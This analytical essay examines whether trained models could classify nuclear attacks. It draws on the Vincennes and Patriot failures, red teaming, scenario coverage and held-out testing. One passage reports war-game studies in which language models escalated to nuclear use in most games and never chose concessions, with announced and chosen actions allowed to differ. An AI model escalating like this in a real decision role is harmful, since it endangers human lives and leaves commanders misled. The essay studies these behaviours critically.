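The crew of the USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, records that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, which served both military and civilian aircraft. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. The Vincennes was also in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when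 the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, and headed towards the ship.

The label "F-14" came from a mismatched signal. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The ship's IFF equipment did not follow the selected aircraft automatically, so it kept reading replies from the area around the airport. It picked up a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and unusual atmospheric conditions that day would have allowed the signal to reach the ship. The code appeared only briefly, but the operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the airliner's track on the ship's large display.

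The label then affected how the crew interpreted later evidence. The ship radioed several warnings, and the lack of an answer was one of Captain Will Rogers's reasons for firing. Some warnings on the military distress frequency addressed an "Iranian F-14" or an "Iranian aircraft fighter". An airline pilot who heard them would have had no reason to think they were for him. The investigators thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the international distress frequency.

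The ship's recorded sensor data show that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It transmitted a civilian code throughout and stayed inside its air corridor, about three miles from the centre line. But in the last minute or so, a petty officer who relayed information about aircraft repeatedly reported that it was descending, and towards the end he was shouting. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on these reports without checking the display in front of him, where the correct altitude was available.

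A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist flew to Bahrain to help explain why the crew's memories differed from the recordings. The investigators drew on their work to suggest that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to make it fit "a preconceived scenario". They called this scenario fulfilment, in which a person who is already sure what is happening may reject or misread contradictory information without any intention to deceive. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The aircraft passed through that altitude only while it was falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

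The evidence for scenario fulfilment is suggestive but not conclusive. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, considered fatigue and combat stress part of the most reasonable explanation, and quoted the medical team's view that scenario fulfilment "could seem as applying in this case". The investigators also considered a simpler mistake, that the petty officer might have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two figures on his screen. An aircraft's range falls as it approaches a ship, even if it is climbing. But even if that happened, an experienced officer still accepted an unlikely report, probably because it fitted what he expected.

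Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Crist disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching and not answering. Crist thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view is more persuasive. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but held back because the ship had detected no fighter radar signals, so the evidence seems to have mattered to him. Fogarty's team also wrote that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system.

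That last judgement is a good argument for automation. The ship's Aegis combat system measured the aircraft correctly while people misreported it. But Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, let alone its purpose, and a program that tried to do so would have needed examples. The records of challenges by American ships in the Gulf would have been a poor source. Of the 150 challenges the ships made in the month to 2 July, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the airspace controlled from Oman. A model trained on the challenges would have learned that almost no aircraft near an American ship was an airliner.

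The immediate fault was mostly human, but the investigators found no culpable conduct, and much of the crew's mistaken picture came from warnings they had good reason to take seriously. The investigators also found that expected conditions of use mattered, because the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean. The large display could not show altitude in real time. They recommended training in which some practice targets fly like airliners near simulated attackers. Ding (2024) goes further, arguing that choices by procurement officials and contractors during software development were central to both this accident and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, without denying human error.

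The false picture persisted for a while after the shooting. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account, of an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor, with the investigation's findings. Fogarty's report is also open to question. It puts part of the blame on Iran for letting the airliner fly near the fighting, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the ship in Iranian territorial waters, where it was pursuing the gunboats.

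### How far the comparison goes

Patriot and Aegis crews had to identify single objects, and better measurements could in principle have settled whether each was a Scud, a Tornado or an airliner. An attack classifier would have to judge the purpose of a group of launches, which better radar wouldn't always reveal, so the conventional cases probably understate the difficulty it would face.

The inquiries also had unusually good evidence. GAO's staff could examine the program instructions that caused the clock error, and the British board could criticise written criteria. If the system had used a trained model, the board might have had no such rule to read. However, these three cases exaggerate the danger in another respect, because investigators study disasters far more closely than routine successes. Patriot's record against the nine Iraqi missiles shows that a system can have a serious flaw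 in its threat definition and still work well against the enemy it was built for.

Conventional forces can correct their systems between attacks, though they do not always do so in time. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the 1991 war, using what crews learned from each Scud launch, but the most important change arrived a day late. Patriot later shot down the F-18, killing its pilot, before the Army had fixed the problems behind the Tornado shootdown. A nuclear warning system might never be corrected after its first real attack, because that attack could kill the people who would learn from it.

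Nuclear warning staff can still learn from harmless events, but only about false alarms. Engineers who correct a system only after false alarms will tend to make it slower to report an attack, and they will have no missed attacks from which to learn that they have gone too far.

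## Can a model recognise an attack nobody imagined?

After the Patriot failures, investigators could compare the enemy that engineers had described with the one that arrived. Nobody can do that for a nuclear attack, so the case against relying on a trained attack classifier rests on an argument in five steps:

1. There are no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from.
2. Every nuclear attack in the training data is therefore invented.
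3. Invented attacks contain only what analysts imagined.
4. A model recognises only what resembles its training data.
5. The model will therefore miss or misread an attack that nobody imagined.

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as "imagined" and what counts as "resembles".

### From missile defence software to learned models

An older version of the argument concerned ordinary software. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. He gave his reasons in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He argued that programmers have to make assumptions about the enemy's weapons to decide how the software recognises a target, how often it samples the sensors and how it filters out noise. If the enemy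 changed some of its weapons' characteristics on the day of battle, the software would probably have "subtle but fatal errors".

Programmers could not find the errors beforehand because no realistic test was possible, and the war would be over before they could fix them. Parnas thought military software becomes reliable only through such repairs. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to correct programs, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

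In 2021 Simpson and colleagues gave an early, clear statement of the argument as it applies to learned models, and extended it from the enemy's weapons to the enemy's strategy. A military has no data on future wars, so it has to train a model on synthetic data, which carries its beliefs about the enemy into the model. Simpson and colleagues therefore expected a model to misread a new strategy. They were writing about military command in general, but their reasoning closely fits nuclear warning.

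They also described a dilemma for simulation builders. A very detailed simulated battlefield is hard to check against reality and ties the model to a narrow set of scenarios, while a highly abstract one leaves out the details that would reveal an unusual enemy plan. Frequent retraining doesn't solve this, because engineers can keep updating a model that was wrong from the start.

At about the same time, Anand, Arias and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Preemptive Discussions* that deep learning for nuclear early warning would have to use artificial datasets, because no operational data on nuclear attacks exists. They worried that the artificial data might not represent real conditions, whereas Simpson and colleagues asked whose beliefs about the enemy it would contain.

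### Real launches without a real opening

Even without nuclear attacks to learn from, a model can learn from other real data. According to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, the satellites supply data on thousands of non-missile events a year, including fires, explosions and plane crashes. American intelligence also keeps a catalogue of missile and aircraft signatures from around the world.

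Regional wars have added many real salvos to the record. FDD's Long War Journal's *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (2026) lists 15 Iranian operations between January 2024 and June 2026, involving about 2,400 missiles in total. The smallest involved two missiles, and the largest involved more than 1,400 over almost six weeks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* reports that American satellites gave warning of the strikes in April and October 2024. Combs (2026), in *No one can hear you screen*, quotes General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, as saying that the United States can detect Iranian launches and pass the information to its forces in real time.

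An attack classifier would gain much less from these recordings than a launch detector would. In the FDD's Long War Journal list, 12 of the 15 operations have a rationale beginning "Response to", and only one, a salvo of about 30 missiles at Israel in June 2026, is marked as offensive. A model trained on these labels could learn that Iran fires after somebody has struck it or its allies. That may fairly describe Iran's recent conventional wars, but it would help little in recognising how Russia or North Korea would open a nuclear one.

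Even real attacks take judgement to label. Iran presented its strike on Kuwait and Bahrain on 3 June 2026 as a reply to American strikes, while the compilers of the list thought a breakdown of the ceasefire was the more likely explanation. An engineer who used that strike as a training example would have to choose one of these explanations as its label.

An enemy can also change its method between attacks. In April 2024 Iran sent drones and cruise missiles along with ballistic missiles. In October, as FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) explains, it left out the slower weapons and fired more ballistic missiles, which shortened Israel's tactical warning and gave its crews no time to reload their interceptor launchers. A classifier trained on the April attack might have relied on drones appearing hours before the missiles, which did not happen in October.

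### What a simulator can add

The claim that invented attacks contain only what analysts imagined is too strong if taken literally, because a computer can combine the ingredients of an attack at random. Take the made-up menu of actors, weapons, launch regions, sizes, timings, targets and political situations described earlier, which allowed 72,000 combinations. If a program draws 100,000 attacks from this menu, with every combination equally likely, the share of combinations that it can expect to produce at least once is

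1 − (1 − 1/72,000)^100,000 ≈ 75%

A library of 200 handwritten scenarios covered less than 0.3% of the same menu. An analyst would never have thought of most of the randomly drawn attacks.

People still choose the menu. If none of its five target sets includes the ground stations that control satellites, random draws will never produce an attack on them. Giving every combination the same chance is also a choice about how to weight scenarios. It makes a one-missile attack as common as a very large one, and it gives a minor nuclear power a massive arsenal as often as it gives one to Russia. Removing the absurd combinations would require the judgements about the enemy that random sampling was supposed to avoid.

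Weather scientists have a more refined method for creating plausible extreme storms that nobody has observed. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and looked for small changes in the initial weather that would turn it into something like Hurricane Sandy, which swung west and struck the American East Coast in 2012. Their program measured how far the forecast storm was from the target, calculated how each starting value contributed to the difference, adjusted those values slightly and repeated the process. It produced a storm with a track like Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower, which generally means a stronger storm. The method also worked on four other Atlantic hurricanes.

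Nobody had imagined these storms, so a simulator can produce surprises. But Hakim and Agrawal chose the kind of outcome to look for, and their weather model could calculate the effect of each small change because air and water follow known laws. A similar search for enemy war plans would need a formula for how a government reacts to a threat. Simpson and colleagues quote another researcher's warning that algorithms trained in simulations that "do not even have physics to fall back on" may be useless.

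Analysts who know about the problem still have to start from some picture of the war. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, list shortcomings in training data among the ways AI could increase nuclear risk. They also state their four starting assumptions, one of which is that the most likely paths to nuclear use run through a major conventional war. Most analysts agree, and stating the assumption lets readers challenge it. If the same team had written a scenario library, though, the assumption would probably have influenced the weights given to the scenarios.

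### How far models generalise

A model can often handle cases that were not in its training data, especially when they follow the same rules as the cases that were. For example, *Threat determination for radiation detection from the Remote Sensing Laboratory* (2019), a study from a US nuclear security laboratory, describes two models that were trained on simulated radiation spectra and then performed well on measured ones. Training on simulated spectra worked because nuclear physics determines what a radioactive source emits, whoever owns it.

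Training on a wider variety of objects can also help. When Liiv and colleagues added nearly 20,000 colour photographs of birds to their simulated infrared drones, some versions of one drone detector improved, apparently because the birds gave it more varied flying shapes to learn from, though the gain for the best version was small.

Weather forecasting provides some of the best recent evidence, because scientists can test learned models against new storms every year. Earlier evaluations had found that these models did poorly on record-breaking weather and severe tropical cyclones, so researchers suspected that they worked only in conditions common in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a test of three leading models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models improved on a standard physics-based forecast by a larger margin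 near cyclones than globally.

That is good evidence against the view that learned models always fail on rare events. However, the historical record contains many cyclones and no nuclear missile attacks. The evaluation also found that after engineers adjusted the operational models using a second set of weather data, the models had learned that set's relationship between wind and pressure, but the strength of the storms they forecast still followed the original training data. If engineers updated an attack classifier with better scenarios, it might likewise learn the new launch patterns but keep the old library's assumption about how large an attack usually is.

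A model could also avoid the error by reporting that an event is unfamiliar, which a classifier with a fixed list of classes can't do. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei and colleagues, 2022), by a team that included the US Army's research laboratory, adds a component for rejecting unknown targets to a target-recognition program. The program did better than many earlier methods on two collections of images. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes a harder test, in which several programs were trained on radar images of seven kinds of vehicle and then tested with three more kinds added. Every program did worse with the unknown vehicles included. The programs that were best at sorting familiar vehicles also tended to handle the unknown ones best, so ordinary accuracy is useful, though it doesn't guarantee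 that a program will recognise something as unfamiliar.

These results suggest that the last step of the argument should be a matter of probability. Let c be the chance that the planners imagined something close enough to the real attack. Then

chance of error = c × error rate on imagined attacks + (1 − c) × error rate on unimagined attacks

Suppose c is 50%, and the model errs on 5% of attacks like those in its library and 60% of the others. Its chance of getting the real attack wrong is 32.5%. If better generalisation cut the 60% to 20%, that chance would fall to 12.5%. A conventional test on the library would show a 5% error rate in both cases, so the people approving the model would not know which version they had.

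### Whether officers would do better

Critics of AI in nuclear warning often add that humans cope better with the unexpected. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the working group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, made this case in a debate in January 2025. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* quotes him as saying that "humans can flexibly respond to novel conditions, and AI can't". He expected an AI system to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. He also feared that good performance throughout peacetime could lead officers to stop checking the system before the crisis came.

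His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, argued that AI could give a President more time by recognising patterns and calculating flight paths faster. Their positions conflict less than the debate format suggests, because Mineiro's best example, calculating flight paths, is a physics problem, while Scharre was mainly worried about judging a situation that nobody had faced before.

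Scharre's claim is too absolute, since the cyclone results show learned models doing well on some rare events. A general-purpose language model could also read a notice like the one Norway sent before its 1995 rocket launch, and it could describe an attack that it had no category for. But much of what it had learned about nuclear war would come from published strategists, so it might share their expectations. No published experiment seems to compare models with warning officers on an attack that neither had trained for.

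Officers also learn from invented attacks. BBC's *Sparring in space* describes a drill at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where a crew responded to a simulated launch from Iran. A month earlier, the same unit had tracked a real Iranian salvo aimed at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. That time the unit had received an unusual advance warning, which gave it information the satellites could not have provided.

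People also fit unrelated events into the pattern they fear. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which then called for a single all-out nuclear strike against the Soviets. The jets turned out to be a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

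In 1985, Parnas noted that designers of expert systems copy the rules human experts use, and asked whether anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. The same doubt applies to attack characterisation, because nobody has watched a nuclear war begin and so no officer has proven skill at recognising one.

Officers do have some advantages, since they can telephone another command post, distrust a new computer as Petrov did, or admit that they don't know. They also know many things that a system's designers never thought to include. When the Moon caused a false alarm in 1960, the warning system put the certainty of a massive Soviet attack at 99.9%, according to Borning. An officer who knew that the Moon had just risen could have worked out the cause.

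The officers' advantages come mostly from outside information and the freedom to withhold an answer, and engineers could give a model some of both. In a crisis, officers would also lose part of their advantage. Borning thought human judgement was essential in stopping the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but that officers would be less ready to blame the computer during a time of great tension or a conventional war.

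### How far the argument holds for each task

Suppose no scenario writer has imagined a country firing six missiles of a familiar type from a converted cargo ship at the ground stations that control another country's satellites. A launch detector trained on tests and regional wars should still detect the hot exhausts. It might report them with less confidence if it had learned to treat heat sources in empty ocean as false alarms, and a missile with a new kind of engine would be harder to detect.

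Counting missiles depends mainly on sensors. After Iran's attack in October 2024, Israel reported fewer missiles than Iran did, while the American figure agreed with Iran's. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that American satellites detected all 200 or so launches within seconds, whereas Israeli radars counted only the missiles that came within their range. Beliefs about Iranian strategy would not have changed either count. Counting warheads among decoys, however, relies on a threat model.

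Physics also determines where the missiles will land. For a short flight, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth,

range = speed² × sin(2 × launch angle) / gravity

where the speed and angle are those at the moment the engines stop. A missile travelling at 2,000 metres per second at 45 degrees would fly about 408 kilometres, and a 1% error in the measured speed would move the predicted impact by about 8 kilometres. The enemy's plans don't enter the formula, although a weapon that manoeuvres in flight would not follow it. Deciding which building near the impact point is the target does require a view of what the enemy wants.

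A classifier that can choose only among "disarming first strike", "limited regional strike" and "no attack" might well choose the limited strike. That label would be partly right, but it would hide that the victim was about to lose control of its satellites. The sensor data would reveal even less about the attack's purpose, because the same six tracks could be a punishment, a signal of resolve or the preparation for a much larger attack.

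The gradings in this table are inferences from the evidence above, because nobody has publicly tested a deployed nuclear warning model on all five tasks.

| Task | What the answer mainly depends on | How far the argument holds | Whether officers would do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Heat, brightness and movement | Slightly; new missiles and unfamiliar harmless events cause most of the difficulty | Rarely, except by recognising an odd harmless cause |
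| Counting | Sensor coverage and precision | Slightly for launches, more for warheads among decoys | Rarely |
| Locating targets | Laws of motion | Slightly for impact points, more for manoeuvring weapons and for choosing among nearby targets | Sometimes, with good intelligence |
| Naming the kind of attack | Classes and weights that planners chose | Largely, unless the attack fits a broad class or the model can report it as unfamiliar | Sometimes, with outside information |
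| Inferring purpose | Politics and the enemy leaders' thinking | Almost completely | Only with outside information, and not reliably |

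## Ways to widen and test the set of imagined attacks

How an attack classifier labels an attack depends on classes and weights that planners chose. Planners can try to improve those choices by imagining more attacks. Engineers can measure how badly the classifier does on attacks missing from its training and restrict what it reports. No public record shows anyone trying these remedies on a nuclear warning model, so the evidence comes from war games, other kinds of planning and worked examples.

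### Red teams

A red team, a group that plays the enemy, could widen a threat library by studying the sensors and the planners' list of expected attacks, then writing an opening attack that the list leaves out. Their employer could pay them for each attack that the classifier misses or misreads, to encourage them to look for strange ones. A useful exercise is to write a short story in which a foreign leader decides to fire first for reasons that make sense to that leader, and only then work out what the satellites would detect.

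Red teams in military games can surprise their own side. In the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the simulated enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the other side could not intercept them, and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and carried on, because they had other things to test. Van Riper complained that they had scripted the result. A red team working on a threat library would have the same trouble if the planners could reject its scenarios as unrealistic.

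Games can also change what officials believe. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, credits Proud Prophet, the 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, with helping to move US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The Pentagon's search for limited nuclear options in 2026 suggests that officials have forgotten that lesson or no longer accept it.

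A red team may share the planners' training, and people who warn about neglected attacks often have a particular one in mind. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, opened a paper with Schelling's warning about dismissing contingencies that look strange, then argued that limited nuclear war was not improbable. By the following summer, limited war was the main theme of the Pentagon's statements. A red team that took the foundation's advice would have added an attack that planners were already studying. Historians and regional specialists might suggest less familiar attacks, but few of them hold security clearances.

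### Listing the combinations

Planners can list every feature of an attack and the possible values of each, then work through the combinations rather than rely on inspiration. The invented menu used earlier has seven features and 72,000 combinations, too many for people to write by hand. Software testers face a similar problem with programs that have many settings, and they often settle for testing every pair of values at least once.

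The invented menu contains only 523 such pairs, for example "minor nuclear power" with "targets in space", and each scenario covers 21 of them. Covering every pairing of the menu's six weapon classes and six attack sizes takes at least 36 scenarios. A computer program could probably cover all 523 pairs with fewer than 60 scenarios. A library of 200 handwritten scenarios could easily miss many pairs, because people tend to write variations on attacks they already have in mind.

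Covering every pair of features can miss attacks that are distinctive only because of three or more features together. Covering every group of three would take at least 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 scenarios. Some combinations are impossible, and a person still has to decide how to label each remaining attack.

The list of rejected combinations may be the most useful product. If planners must write a reason for each rejection, reviewers can separate facts, such as that a country has no missile submarines, from judgements, such as that no leader would be reckless enough to fire three missiles at a silo field. They could then give the judgements to a red team to challenge.

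Systematic listing cannot find a feature or value that is missing from the menu. If the menu allows launches only from silos, trucks, submarines and aircraft, no combination will include the converted cargo ship from the previous section's example. The National Academies committee also wanted analysts to address the assumptions underlying their scenarios, which include the choice of menu.

### Exploratory modelling

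Analysts can also examine how an attack would look under many different beliefs. Paul Davis, an analyst at the research institute RAND, argued in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance* (1988) that the outcome of a war in Europe would depend on scores of factors, so analysts should consider a vast range of plausible scenarios. He wanted them to use both human games and detailed simulation, because simpler methods left out surprise, deception and the imperfect decisions that people make. RAND continued this work for decades, and Davis drew on that experience in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012).

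Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed a related method called robust decision making. Analysts start with a proposed policy and a computer model of its effects. They run the model thousands of times with different values for everything they are unsure about, search the results for conditions in which the policy fails, and then revise the policy. They don't have to agree first on how likely each condition is. Water managers have used the method to plan for droughts.

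In nuclear planning, the method could test the judgement that a leader would never launch a particular attack. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has published a decision model of limited nuclear use in a conventional war. The laboratory's analysts examine how the attacker's choices depend on his perceptions of the defender's capabilities and likely responses, then vary the inputs to see which ones matter.

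A much simpler model, with invented numbers, shows the idea. Suppose a leader would gain 1 if a small nuclear strike ended the war on good terms, and lose 3 if the other side replied with nuclear weapons. If p is the leader's estimate of the chance that the other side will not reply, the leader strikes when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 > value of waiting

If waiting has a value of 0, the leader strikes only when p is above 75%. An analyst who thinks the leader would put p at 60% would therefore remove the attack from the library. But if the leader is already losing and expects to lose 1 by waiting, the strike makes sense whenever p is above 50%. The analyst may be confident about p and wrong about how desperate the leader feels. Analysts can run the model over the whole plausible range of both p and the value of waiting to find the beliefs that would make the attack attractive, then ask whether a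 real leader might hold them.

Nobody can check such a model against a nuclear war. The National Research Council's *U.S. Air Force Strategic Deterrence Analytic Capabilities* (2014) lists exploratory analysis and robust decision making among methods for studying deterrence, but notes that its ratings of the methods are subjective. Changing a model's inputs also leaves its structure the same. The formula above describes a leader who weighs gains against losses, so no choice of inputs will make it represent an officer who fires without orders or a government that believes a false warning.

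### Scenarios written by language models

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write scenarios much faster than people. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, consider scenario writing the most immediate high-value use of these models in war games. They suggest organisers could also use the models to look for logical gaps in a scenario before a game, and to help players think through what an enemy might do.

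The most detailed evidence of how language models portray a nuclear crisis comes from games they played themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a preprint from King's College London, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice until both had moved. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, described only in words, ranging from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

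At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack. Full-scale nuclear war occurred in three games. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved conceding something. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. It was mostly restrained in its four open-ended games against the other models and lost them all, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight games with a deadline and won six.

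Some headlines made the results sound more extreme than they were. The summary in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also gives 95% as the share of games with tactical nuclear use, so the same number describes both threats and attacks. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose nuclear use in at most 11% of its moves. The two figures are compatible. An average game had about 31 moves by the two sides together, and if each move had a 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, the chance of at least one strike would be

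1 − 0.9^31 ≈ 96%

The post's main criticism concerns a rule that Payne added to simulate accidents. After a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and it never made an action milder. As Payne also reports, this rule caused two of the three full-scale nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. The game's scoring also rewarded escalation, since the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity.

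Critics disagree about why the models escalated. Panda and Reddie blame the text the models learned from. Famous books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, while much less has been written on how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie argue that games played by language models provide data about the models, not about how people would behave.

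*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the rules of the game may matter more. League and Dawson simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, with AI players who wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, even after the organisers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game led to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goal or the free-form moves explained the difference from Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only those two conditions. Payne's scoring rule and the effect of deadlines also suggest that the rules explain at least part of the escalation.

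For a threat library, both explanations matter. If the training text is skewed, a language model asked for 10,000 ways a nuclear war might begin will write many versions of what strategists have already published. If the instructions matter more, the scenarios will depend on the wording of the request. League and Dawson also report that in their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Rerunning the same model won't remove a bias that every run shares, but using several models, with prompts in several languages, would help reveal it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation, so it might show whether models can represent restraint.

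James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, is more worried about what happens after people read the scenarios. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), he calls machine-made pictures of the future "synthetic foresight" and describes three dangers. Officials who repeatedly see a rare path to nuclear war may come to think of it as normal. Software may present an ambiguous action as clear evidence of hostile intent. And one side may act on a simulated threat, leading the other side to treat that action as a real threat.

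Johnson illustrates the last danger with a fictional Taiwan crisis in 2028. American software estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa, so American forces raise their alert level. Chinese software interprets the alert as preparation for an attack and recommends readying China's forces. When China moves its missiles, the American estimate rises to 95%. Johnson wrote the story with the help of language models, so it shows that such a loop is conceivable but not how likely it is. RYaN is better evidence, because Moscow's demand for signs of an attack did produce more reports of them. Johnson also accepts that under the right institutions, AI could support restraint.

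Machine-written scenarios can make an attack classifier overweight rare paths to war. If 400 of 1,000 scenarios begin with a nuclear strike over Taiwan, the classifier gives that attack a weight of 40%. Planners can correct the weights afterwards, but the corrected weights will again be their own opinions.

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, sees value in this sort of calculation. He imagines a model estimating that, if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons, there would be a 10% chance of a Chinese nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the estimate as one input and make the decisions themselves. Peters argues that if models can predict such responses better than people, it would be irresponsible not to use them. However,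 the record of nuclear crises is too short to show whether 10% is a better estimate than 1% or 30%.

### Holding out a whole family of attacks

In a held-out scenario test, engineers remove a whole family of attacks from training and then test the model on it. An ordinary test uses new records of the kinds of attack the model has already learned.

Suppose a library has five families of attack: disarming strikes, strikes on leaders, regional nuclear use, small salvos by minor powers, and demonstration shots. Engineers remove every demonstration shot, train the model on the other four families, and test it on all five. They score only whether the model detects an attack, because it can't be expected to name a type it has never seen. It detects 98% of attacks in the four familiar families and 35% of the demonstration shots.

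If each family counts equally, the average is

(98 + 98 + 98 + 98 + 35) / 5 = 85.4%

If demonstration shots make up 2% of the test records, as in the invented library of 200 scenarios, the average is

0.98 × 98 + 0.02 × 35 = 96.7%

The second score is barely lower than the 98% that a model with no gap would get, even though this model misses about two in three demonstration shots. Because the planners gave these attacks a low weight, the failure barely affects the average. Engineers should therefore report the score for each family separately and repeat the test five times, removing a different family each time. This takes five rounds of training instead of one.

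This kind of test worked in the fibre-optic alarm study, where the researchers learned how confidently the classifier could be wrong only by testing it on causes they had left out of training.

After the test, engineers would probably train the final model on all five families, including demonstration shots. That model should recognise demonstration shots much better, so the 35% is a rough estimate of how it would do on a sixth family that nobody has written. A real attack of an unforeseen kind could be easier or harder to recognise than any of the five.

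The test also depends on how engineers divide attacks into families. If they remove demonstration shots over the Pacific but keep those over the Atlantic, the model still trains on nearly the same attack. Repeated use weakens the test too, because engineers who keep adjusting a model until it does well on the missing family are in effect training on it. An independent office could prevent this by writing some families in secret and testing each model on them only once. Its staff would still have to imagine the attacks, and if the staff came from the same commands as the scenario writers, the attacks they imagined might not be very surprising.

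### Changing what the model reports

A classifier could have an extra answer for events unlike any in its training data. Engineers would measure how far each event lies from the training examples and set a threshold beyond which the classifier gives this answer. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar attacks but also flags more harmless events. Hart and Goldwater's counts for 1979, 78 serious conference calls and 1,544 routine ones, give an idea of how many harmless events might be flagged. The table assumes that the classifier judged all the routine events, and the figures in its other two columns are invented.

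| Share of routine events flagged as unfamiliar | Extra alerts a year | Share of unfamiliar attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 2 | 30% |
| 1% | about 15 | 60% |
| 5% | about 77 | 85% |

At the most sensitive setting, the extra alerts would roughly double the number of serious calls. That seems tolerable in peacetime, when a call takes a few people a few minutes. But officers who receive an odd alert every five days, always with a harmless cause, may stop taking them seriously. An enemy could also cause strange events deliberately. And in a large conventional war, so much might be unfamiliar that the model would send these alerts almost continuously, just when leaders most wanted its help.

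The answer also relies on a new attack producing unfamiliar data, and an attack that uses known missiles on normal paths may not. Officers would need to know that "unfamiliar" doesn't mean "harmless", which is easy to forget under pressure.

Another approach is to leave out the name of the attack. The system would report, for example, that five missiles had left one base, where and when they would probably land, and how soon a radar could confirm them. It could also report the most damage the launches could do. If each missile carries at most three warheads, five missiles can hit at most 15 separate targets, so a country with hundreds of silos would keep most of its missiles. That calculation still depends on the threat model's estimate of three warheads per missile, but it requires no guess about what the enemy wants.

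Military advisers would still have to tell the President what the launches meant, and they might do it less consistently than software. On the USS Vincennes, crew members labeled an airliner an F-14 while the ship's computer was tracking it correctly. But people may find it easier to question an officer's opinion than a label shown on every screen with a percentage.

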